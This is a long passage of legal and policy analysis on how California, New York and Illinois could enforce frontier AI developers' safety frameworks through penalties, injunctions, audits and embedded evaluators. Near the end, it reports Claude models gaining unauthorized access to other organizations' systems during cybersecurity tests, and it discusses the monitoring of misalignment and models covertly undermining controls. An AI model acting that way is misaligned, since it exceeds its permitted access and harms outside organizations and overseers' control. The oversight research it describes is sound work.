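A nonprofit can still meet the requirement of lost money or property without being a customer of the company. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' association had opposed an insurer's policy on referrals to doctors outside its network. The association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, and the California Supreme Court held that diverting staff time this way could count as lost money or property. The organization must have spent the time pursuing a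 mission it already had, and it can't count the cost of preparing the lawsuit.

The four nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to address the dangers of the defendants' models. Public Citizen has worked on consumer issues for decades, so it could plausibly show that AI took staff away from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder because its purpose is to work on AI safety, and it would need to show which of its other projects suffered.

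Their theory would be weaker for a claim based on SB 53. Suppose Anthropic skipped a security test its framework required, and Public Citizen had spent $200,000 that year on AI risk in general. Public Citizen would have spent nearly all of that money even if Anthropic had run the test, so the breach didn't cause the loss. It would have a better case if it learned of the missing test and paid staff to warn hospitals that used the model. But outsiders rarely learn about such breaches in time, so private enforcement of frameworks is unlikely even if the law allows it.

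### How a judge weighs the harm

Lawsuits take years to reach trial, so a plaintiff who wants to stop a model usually asks for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial. The judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and compares the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

Under *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a court can't grant a preliminary injunction, whatever the balance of harm, unless the plaintiff has some possibility of winning. The nonprofits therefore have to show a plausible violation of the law first. They might argue that human extinction would be worse than any loss to five companies, so even a small chance of preventing it justifies a halt, but that argument wouldn't be enough on its own. They would also need evidence that the danger could arrive before trial.

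Judges treat governments more favorably. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a waste company from accepting wastes that its land-use permit allegedly didn't allow. The California Supreme Court set out a test with three stages:

1. The government shows that it will probably win and that the law it is enforcing specifically provides for injunctions.
2. The court then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.
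3. If the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the presumption disappears and the court compares the actual harms.

The presumption exists because legislators who provide for injunctions have already decided that the conduct harms the public and that a court order is a suitable response. The Attorney General could rely on the UCL, which specifically provides for injunctions. A developer would reply that the legislature made no such decision about violations of frameworks, because SB 53 provides only for a penalty. That reasonable argument might persuade a judge to require evidence that the breach was dangerous. Such evidence would often be available, since frameworks are supposed to deal with catastrophic risks.

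A large company can lose under this test even if the order would be very disruptive. In 2020, a California appeals court applied the test and upheld a preliminary injunction that barred Uber and Lyft from classifying their drivers as independent contractors, although the companies said the order would force them to restructure their businesses. But the state was enforcing an employment statute that expressly allowed injunctions, which is a much firmer basis than a general claim that frontier AI is a nuisance.

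California also normally requires private plaintiffs, but not the state itself, to post a bond before a preliminary injunction takes effect. The bond covers the defendant's losses if the court later finds that it shouldn't have granted the order. A judge could set it in the billions of dollars for a halt at five of the world's largest AI developers.

Courts can also refuse a UCL injunction that would require them to do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to enforce staffing rules at nursing homes, partly because enforcement would have required technical decisions better suited to an agency. The defendants will very likely cite this line of cases. A judge who froze frontier AI would have to decide, probably for years, which new models exceeded the limit and how much research an AI system could do by itself.

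The nonprofits can answer that no agency currently makes these decisions, so the judge has none to defer to. They can also cite the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which states that safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care". This suggests that legislators didn't think disclosure was enough. But the passage is a legislative finding, and due care is much less restrictive than a ban. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers were cautious about the prospects of suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

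### How specific the order must be

A company that disobeys an injunction can be fined for contempt, and its officers can be jailed, so the order must make clear what it prohibits. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about an injunction against gang members in San Jose, the California Supreme Court held that an order must be reasonably specific but need not be perfectly precise.

The nonprofits would have difficulty meeting even that standard with their main request. If Anthropic's next model scored 5 points higher than its predecessor on a programming test but 3 points lower on a biology test, Anthropic couldn't easily tell whether it was "more capable". The same problem would arise with a smaller model that did the same work at half the cost. The judge could define capability by a set of tests or by the computing power used in training, but companies might then improve their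 models in ways the definition didn't cover.

The word "autonomously" creates a similar problem in the second request. An AI system that chooses its own experiments and trains new models overnight is clearly conducting research autonomously. It is less clear whether a system is doing so when it writes most of the training code and an engineer approves each change after a quick look.

An order based on a framework can be much more precise, because the company has already written the rule. If Saltmarsh promised to have outside testers try for thirty days to steal its weights, the judge could copy that requirement into the order. But an order based on a promise of only "appropriate" safeguards would be as vague as the promise.

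### Speech and work in other states

A developer might object that an order against a model violates the First Amendment. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court accepted that computer code can be protected speech. But it also held that a court could restrict the publication of code to protect a trade secret, because the reason for the restriction was unrelated to the ideas the code expressed, as long as the order burdened no more speech than necessary. By the same reasoning, an order to finish securing a model's weights before release would have a good chance of surviving, since it wouldn't concern what the model outputs. It would be much harder to show that an indefinite ban on better models was no broader than necessary.

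Sokhansanj notes that if courts accepted xAI's free-speech arguments against AB 2013, SB 53's disclosure rules would also be in question. Those arguments concern laws that force companies to publish information, whereas an injunction to carry out a safeguard would require conduct. Still, if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, there might be no published rule left to enforce.

California courts presume that the UCL doesn't apply to conduct in other states. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply it to overtime that nonresidents had worked elsewhere, even though the company had made the decision about their pay in California. A developer whose data centers were in Texas could argue that its training runs took place there and so fall outside the UCL. The Attorney General would respond that the developer broke its SB 53 duty at its California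 headquarters and endangered Californians.

Neither side would be sure to win that argument about training. The question is easier for deployment, because selling a model to people in California is conduct in California. A judge who wanted to avoid the question about training could limit an order to those sales, but this would do little to reduce a risk such as theft of the model's weights.

### A sample order against Anthropic

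Suppose Anthropic's compliance framework contains this invented sentence: "We will not deploy a model at the second tier for automated research, or use it extensively inside the company, until an outside tester has confirmed our protections for its weights." Suppose also that Anthropic releases such a model anyway in March 2027, with three months of security work left.

The Attorney General could sue under both laws, seeking a penalty under SB 53 and an order under the UCL. The breach would be simple to prove from the contract with the outside tester, or from the absence of one. The Attorney General could then propose this order:

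> Anthropic shall not offer the model to customers or use it extensively inside the company until an independent tester confirms that the protections listed in Anthropic's framework are in place.

This order has all four parts of a pause condition, and Anthropic wrote most of it. The judge wouldn't have to decide how much AI risk society should accept. Anthropic could dispute what "extensively" means, but the judge could settle that by listing the permitted uses, such as security testing.

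An order to stop all training would go far beyond Anthropic's promise, which was to delay the deployment and internal use of one model. Training another model might not break that promise unless researchers used the first one extensively to do it. For such an order, the Attorney General would need a separate legal basis, probably nuisance, and would have to show that no narrower order could protect the public.

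| | Finish the safeguard first | Stop all training |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A breach of SB 53, borrowed by the UCL | Nuisance or a general claim of unfairness |
| What the judge must decide | Whether the tester has confirmed the protections | Which training is dangerous and when it can resume |
| Harm to Anthropic | Lost sales and internal use of one model for up to three months | Loss of its main research program, with no clear end |
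| Work in other states | A smaller problem, at least for sales in California | A serious objection if the data centers are elsewhere |
| Likelihood | Plausible if the framework contains a definite rule | Very unlikely |

The order to finish the safeguard is more likely, mainly because judges usually try to write an injunction that ends the unlawful conduct without prohibiting much else. Anthropic would also struggle to argue that it couldn't bear a delay it had publicly promised to accept.

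The order's wording could change when it takes effect. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a party to do something, but usually not one that prohibits something. An order to "build the protections" could therefore have no effect for a year or more while Anthropic appealed. An order not to deploy the model would more likely apply immediately, if the Attorney General obtained it before the release. If customers were already using the model, Anthropic could argue that the order required it to do something, namely withdraw the model, and that the appeal therefore suspended the order.

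Even a successful case might come late. Bonta took 47 days to get from his subpoena to his lawsuit against OpenAI. If he took as long here, and then gave the usual 16 court days' notice before a hearing on a preliminary injunction, about 69 days would pass:

- 47 days for the investigation
- about 22 calendar days for the notice period
- 90 − 69 = 21 days left before Anthropic finished the work

The order would bring at most three weeks of compliance. An employee's tip before the release could change this considerably, because a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days in an emergency.

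If Anthropic expected the model to bring in $2 billion over the 90 days, losing those three weeks of sales would still cost it about $467 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. An injunction could therefore deter Anthropic much more than the penalty, even if the Attorney General rarely got one in time.

A court could plausibly stop some training if the framework itself contained a promise to stop it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP included a rule requiring this when the required security wasn't ready. If Anthropic had put that rule in its compliance framework, a judge could have ordered it to stop the covered training until the security was ready. The order would still have been dramatic, but the judge would have been enforcing Anthropic's own limit.

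### How an amendment could end the case

If the judge orders Anthropic to finish the safeguard and Anthropic then publishes a new framework that requires only "protections appropriate to the tier", the company could ask the judge to dissolve the order. California law allows a judge to do so when the facts or the law behind an injunction have materially changed, and Anthropic would argue that the release no longer violated anything.

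An injunction is meant to prevent future violations, so a court usually requires some likelihood that the violation will continue or happen again. Judges are often suspicious when a defendant stops only because it was sued, since it could start again once the case is over. That suspicion fits poorly here because Anthropic could continue doing the same thing, which the amendment would have made lawful under SB 53.

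Uber and Lyft escaped their injunction in a comparable way. Twelve days after they lost the appeal in October 2020, California voters approved Proposition 22, which allowed the companies to treat drivers as independent contractors under certain conditions. The injunction never forced them to reclassify anyone. But they and other companies had to spend about $200 million on the campaign and persuade a majority of voters, whereas Anthropic would only need to follow its own procedure for revising a document.

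The amendment wouldn't end the case entirely. The Attorney General could still collect a penalty for the days before it took effect, and could challenge the amendment itself if Anthropic had skipped a step or given a false justification. He might also ask the judge to require advance notice of any further changes. Anthropic would object that SB 53 lets it publish a change up to 30 days after making it, but the UCL gives judges fairly broad power to prevent a proven violation from recurring, so a short notice period might survive.

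An order would last longer if it didn't depend on the framework. If Anthropic had told customers that an outside tester had approved its security when none had, the Attorney General could ask the judge to prohibit the company from selling the model with that claim. Rewriting the framework wouldn't make the claim true, but Anthropic could comply by correcting the claim and keep selling the model without the test. To keep the model off the market even after Anthropic amended its framework, the Attorney General would probably need to prove that the release was a nuisance, which would require evidence of danger, not just of a broken promise.

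## What New York's RAISE Act adds

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, known as the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", regardless of what the developer had promised (New York State Senate, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators pass amendments bringing it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments, which became law on March 27, 2026, replaced nearly the whole text and dropped the ban before it took effect (LegiPlex, 2026).

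The RAISE Act that takes effect on January 1, 2027, therefore works much like SB 53. It requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't require the framework to include a pause.

### How close the two laws are

Delaney and colleagues describe the two laws as having "substantially identical text". Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that New York avoided adding to a patchwork of state rules, because its act "harmonizes directly" with existing ones. That is mostly right. The laws cover the same large developers, define catastrophic risk in the same way, list the same ten topics and prohibit the same misleading statements. The table compares SB 53 with the amended act, whose text the New York State Senate (2026) publishes:

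| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics |
| Duty to comply with it | Yes | Yes |
| Material changes | Publish with a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee that funds oversight |
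| Supervising office | Receives reports, but can't define what a framework needs | Receives reports and can make rules to implement the act |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
| Injunctions in the penalty section | None | None |

New York's act includes the words "in detail" in its requirements for frameworks. California's legislators removed a similar demand, for "specific detail", from their bill. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, says that the two acts use the same language for frameworks, but they differ on this point. A company that writes only that it applies "appropriate" safeguards would have more trouble showing that it has published a valid framework in New York than in California. If it uses one framework for both states, any detail it adds for New York also becomes enforceable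 in California.

A detailed policy can still be lenient. Saltmarsh AI could write ten pages about its chief executive's discretion over releases without promising to hold a model back.

The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one did. If a model caused a death during a long training run, New York could learn of it 12 days before the developer had to tell California. But New York copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so the RAISE Act wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in either.

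New York's act also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists this limit among the main differences between the two laws. The act clearly covers a model on sale to New Yorkers, but it may not cover one that Anthropic uses only at its California offices.

New York's rules on amendment leave the same 30-day gap as California's. California's Attorney General can at least cite SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally, but New York's act contains no such instruction.

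### The deployment ban that New York dropped

The 2025 ban would have worked as a pause condition written by the legislature instead of the company. A developer would have had to stop deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could have resumed once better safeguards made the risk reasonable. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from an AI acting criminally on its own. The developer would have judged the risk first, but a court could have overruled it.

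Suppose Saltmarsh's new model reliably helps novices make a dangerous virus. The company's framework leaves every release decision to the chief executive, who approves this one. Under SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, Saltmarsh can release the model if it has followed its framework and describes the risk honestly. Under the 2025 bill, New York's attorney general could have asked a judge to stop the release, and Saltmarsh couldn't have avoided this by rewriting its framework.

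The ban could also have covered some internal use, because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a model. The bill made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model" and for evaluating that model "or other frontier models". Because the first exception didn't mention other models, a prosecutor could have argued that using a finished model to build its successor counted as deployment. The ban would not have stopped a company from training a dangerous model.

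Critics objected mainly to the word "unreasonable". Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that it gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also thought it left open questions about compliance and enforcement. Reason's argument is somewhat overstated, since the attorney general could have chosen whom to sue, but a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. Courts routinely decide this in negligence cases by weighing the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it.

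Nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe very well. One expert might put the chance that a model helps someone cause mass deaths at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, and a judge would have little experience to draw on in choosing between them. A developer could also have argued that its model created no new risk because a competitor already sold one just as dangerous. The bill didn't say whether that would be a defense.

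The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests or safeguards into a statute, but a weaker one against the deployment ban, because what counted as a reasonable precaution under the ban could have changed with the technology.

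### What else changed in the negotiations

The ban would have been easier to enforce than the current duty to follow a framework, because the 2025 bill also gave the attorney general better evidence and stronger remedies:

| | Bill passed in 2025 | Law in force from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before deployment | Whatever is "appropriate" to prevent unreasonable risk | Whatever the company's framework requires |
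| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such requirement |
| Attorney general's access to the safety plan | On request, with redactions only where federal law requires them | No such right |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Expressly available | Not mentioned |

Developers would also have had to keep dated records of every revision to their safety plans, which would have made it much harder to backdate one.

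The earlier bill also covered more incidents, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a company's controls. Either counted if it provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's July incident could plausibly have met that definition, even though nobody was hurt.

Lawmakers cut some provisions before the bill reached Hochul. The first version had a section on employees' rights (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*), but the version passed in June did not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law has neither the whistleblower protections nor the outside audits of earlier drafts.

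The amendments strengthened the act in a few places. They lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, added the risk of a model evading control, created the supervising office, and removed the requirement that a false statement be made "knowingly". But they also replaced a test based on spending with one based on revenue. A company with little revenue that had spent $150 million on computing for frontier models would have had to meet the 2025 bill's requirements, but now doesn't need a framework.

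### A second enforcer with a rule-making office

From January, a company that breaks its framework may face enforcement by the attorneys general of both California and New York. If California's decides not to sue, or settles without an admission, New York's can still bring a case.

The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations, and New York has no close equivalent of the California rule that lets private plaintiffs base a claim on a violation of another law. New York's consumer protection statute does let private plaintiffs sue over deception, but a company's failure to follow its framework is not necessarily deceptive.

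The supervising office could make a larger difference. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and may consider additional requirements for reporting and publication, so it could probably define what counts as a "material" change to a framework or how much detail "in detail" requires. It could also require companies to send it their frameworks, an option the act expressly mentions. If DIGIT received every new version on the day a company adopted it, the company would find it much harder to hide a revision for 30 days.

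DIGIT probably couldn't require a pause by rule. Its express power to add requirements concerns information, and legislators removed from the bill the duty to install appropriate safeguards. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. A developer would make the same argument against a rule that set a maximum level of risk.

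The act bans large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have registered and paid their share of DIGIT's costs. The registration form asks for names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and the act doesn't let DIGIT reject it because a model is unsafe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The higher penalty for later violations applies to frameworks as well as reports, but the act leaves unclear when a violation counts as "subsequent". New York's attorney general could argue that the second breach in a single lawsuit qualifies. A company could reply that the higher penalty is for repeat offenders, so it applies only after a court has found a first violation. Even the higher penalty, $3 million, is about half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

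### Court orders under Executive Law section 63(12)

New York's attorney general has had a stronger power for decades. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality in business, and to order restitution and damages. Letitia James, the current attorney general, used it in her 2022 lawsuit against Donald Trump over the valuation of his properties.

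A breach of a framework should count as illegality, because the RAISE Act makes compliance a legal duty and New York courts have applied section 63(12) to violations of many other laws. The requirement that the illegality be repeated or persistent is harder to meet, although the section defines both terms broadly. Conduct is repeated if it involves separate illegal acts or "affects more than one person", and persistent if the illegal conduct continues. Selling a model to thousands of customers without a promised safeguard would probably meet either definition, but skipping one test on a model the company never released might meet neither.

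A developer's best objection to an injunction is that New York legislators deleted the clause providing for one. The 2025 bill included it, and amendments to the same act removed it, so a judge could reasonably infer that legislators wanted violations to lead only to penalties. That inference is weaker in California, where legislators dropped injunctions by writing a new bill after a veto.

The attorney general has a better answer in section 1424 of the act, which says that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Section 63(12) was already law when legislators wrote that. On this reading, the deletion still had an effect, because the 2025 bill would have allowed an injunction against any violation, even a single one that affected nobody outside the company, whereas section 63(12) requires repeated or persistent violations. No court has decided the question for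 the RAISE Act, but the attorney general would probably win.

James can also act against some misleading promises without the RAISE Act. The New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists a separate 2026 law that expands the attorney general's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. Like Bonta, she could probably sue over a false claim about a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's RSP.

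### The Anthropic example in both states

In the earlier hypothetical, Anthropic breaks its promise in March 2027 by releasing a model three months before an outside tester can confirm the protections for its weights. Both laws are in force by then. We assume that the release is worldwide and that Anthropic has published the same framework for both states.

The maximum penalties depend on how courts count violations. The New York column treats every violation after the first as subsequent:

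| What counts as a violation | California | New York | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release as a whole | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| The release, plus one false statement about compliance | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Each of the 90 days | $90 million | $268 million | $358 million |

The New York figure in the last row is $1 million for the first day plus $3 million for each of the other 89 days. If a "subsequent" violation means one that follows an earlier judgment, New York's maximum would be the same as California's in every row. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, even the highest total would be about 0.7% of that revenue, so adding New York's penalties still might not make waiting cheaper than releasing.

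New York could also help supply evidence. Like California, DIGIT will receive regular summaries of risks from internal use, and one might show that Anthropic's security work was unfinished, at least if the model was also in use in New York. DIGIT must consider passing these summaries and incident reports to the attorney general where appropriate. It can also send them to "other governmental entities", which seems to include California's Attorney General.

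*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states whose own laws give them fewer documents. But the company decides how informative a summary is, and the RAISE Act doesn't require DIGIT to inspect the records behind it.

An employee might provide better evidence. In September, James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The bill lost its own protections for employees who come forward, but New York's general labor law already protects many who report lawbreaking. An Anthropic engineer in San Francisco could use the New York portal and rely on SB 53's protection against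 retaliation. James could then subpoena the contract with the outside tester, or establish that there wasn't one.

Both states could seek an order keeping the model off the market until the tester had confirmed the protections. California would have to use its Unfair Competition Law, and New York would use section 63(12).

New York's route could be faster. Section 63(12) allows the attorney general to apply for an order on five days' notice, compared with about 22 days for a regular hearing in California. If she also took 47 days to investigate, as Bonta did before suing OpenAI, the earliest hearing would be on day 52. An order that day would leave Anthropic 38 of the 90 days to comply, compared with 21 in California, though a judge facing a novel question about AI might well take longer to rule. New York courts also generally don't require the attorney general to prove irreparable harm under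 this section, so she could concentrate on showing that Anthropic broke the law.

An appeal might also delay the order less in New York. In California, an appeal might automatically suspend an order to withdraw a model that customers already have. In New York, a private company's appeal generally doesn't suspend an injunction automatically, though an appeals court can suspend one.

A New York judge would have a firmer basis for restricting sales to New Yorkers than for restricting sales in Texas or research in California. Anthropic could respond to an order limited to New York sales by blocking the model in the state. That would be inconvenient, since many of the country's largest banks and law firms are there, but researchers in San Francisco could keep using the model to build its successor. California would be better placed to stop that use.

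In New York, as in California, Anthropic could still undermine the order by removing the promise from its framework. Under the 2025 bill, the attorney general could have continued the case by showing that the release created an unreasonable risk, whatever the new framework contained.

### Preparations for January 1, 2027

DIGIT, New York's new AI oversight office, opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register by January 1, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office's first full-time employee, announced in September, was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company and became deputy director. An office of that size would have trouble checking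 whether several of the world's largest companies are following long technical documents.

On November 17, James announced a unit in her own office to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will also provide technical expertise to other investigators and work on privacy, scams and online safety. Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. EconoTimes reported that hiring was still underway. The unit gives New York a team specifically responsible for these cases, but its staff will have to divide their time between them and the unit's other duties.

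Hochul has suggested that the state could look into further safeguards, such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. The state would probably need a new law to require one, for the same reason that DIGIT probably can't order a pause.

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) describes a much stronger bill that State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed at the end of October. The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they had no revenue. They would have to report every three months on how much of their AI research was automated, and state-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices.

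The bill would let the attorney general seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, including the deployment of a model in New York. DIGIT could also limit the computing power that companies use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. This limit would go further than the ban legislators dropped, because it could slow the development of a dangerous model as well as its release. It would also leave the decision to DIGIT, a state office that would need far more technical staff than it has now.

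Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that companies were developing advanced systems faster than they were learning to make them safe. The legislature's two-year session ends in December, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January, as companies begin to comply with the first RAISE Act.

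## Illinois's audits and the problem of detecting a breach

Nobody can penalize a company for breaking its framework, or ask a judge to stop it, without first learning of the breach. A breach is easiest to detect when a company releases a model without a promised safeguard, because outsiders can test the model. Detection is much harder when only the company's own staff are using the model.

Suppose Saltmarsh AI's framework says, "We will not use a new model extensively inside the company until outside testers have spent thirty days trying to defeat its safeguards." In February 2028, Saltmarsh skips the test and gives a new model to all its researchers. It doesn't release the model until June, so for four months hardly anyone outside Saltmarsh could know it had broken its promise.

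### What California receives

SB 53 requires three kinds of reports that might expose a breach, all written by the company:

| Report | Who receives it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report with each new or substantially modified model | The public | Which risk assessments the company claims to have done, and the results | Breaches before the release, and whether the claims are true |
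| Critical safety incident report, within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A serious event that investigators could trace to a breach | A breach that harms nobody |
| Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same office, in confidence | How the company judges those risks | The records behind the summary |

Saltmarsh would owe no public report until June, and no incident report because nothing has gone wrong. The confidential summary is therefore the state's best chance of detecting the breach. If Saltmarsh falsely wrote that outside testers had examined the model, it would commit a second violation. But it could truthfully write that its own staff had found the risks low, without mentioning the missing outside test.

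Employees can report violations to the Attorney General, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation. The Attorney General can also subpoena records, but he accuses OpenAI of having largely failed to comply when he did so.

Sometimes the company doesn't know what happened either. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the search missed. Anthropic found that one in August only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR.

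Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million and had Claude review those. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years, so any outside auditor will have to rely on samples or AI tools.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Developers must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

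The audits apply to large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act closely tracks SB 53's definitions and thresholds, so it should cover essentially the same companies. These developers must also publish frameworks in Illinois and send state officials summaries of internal risks. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

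An auditor's main job is to check whether a company is following its own safety rules. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes the act as setting requirements for access, reporting, retention and publication. These requirements matter because an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to provide can confirm that its documents are consistent, but may never learn of a model that the documents omit.

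A finding of noncompliance doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The Illinois attorney general would have to sue, and private parties can't sue, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, and it probably applies only to repeat violations, as in New York. The finding could still be useful in other states. If Saltmarsh published the same framework everywhere, a published finding that it had skipped the test would give California's attorney general a specific contract to ask for.

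An annual audit would usually come too late to stop a breach. If Saltmarsh's auditor arrived in December 2028, the finding would come ten months after the skipped test and six months after the release. If breaches were spread evenly over the year, the average wait for the next audit would be six months, plus the time the auditor took to write the report. Illinois's audits will therefore do more to support penalties than orders to hold a model back. They may also deter some breaches, because employees will know that an auditor is going to ask for the records.

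### What METR established about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what outsiders can learn. They mostly assess whether Anthropic's models are dangerous rather than whether the company has kept its promises, but either kind of review depends on how much the company lets the reviewer see.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

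Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of the document, and seeing them led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An enforcer who relied on the public version would have judged the monitoring too favorably.

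Reviewers can also find mistakes this way. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, which had argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

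But a reviewer working from a company's report can't easily find an incident the company left out or missed. METR had much deeper access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it couldn't publish most of its best evidence. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the assessment's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

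Readers can learn from those disclosures how much evidence was redacted, but not whether METR interpreted it correctly, and much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. An attorney general could subpoena the unredacted material but would need staff who could interpret it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which testers cannot check by questioning the model. They cannot learn that way, for example, whether the company monitors every internal use of it.

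METR had already tried a broader approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Part of their role would be to verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, which is close to what an enforcer needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's published conclusions but can require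 narrow redactions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Their terms are more restrictive:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
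| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's controls | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
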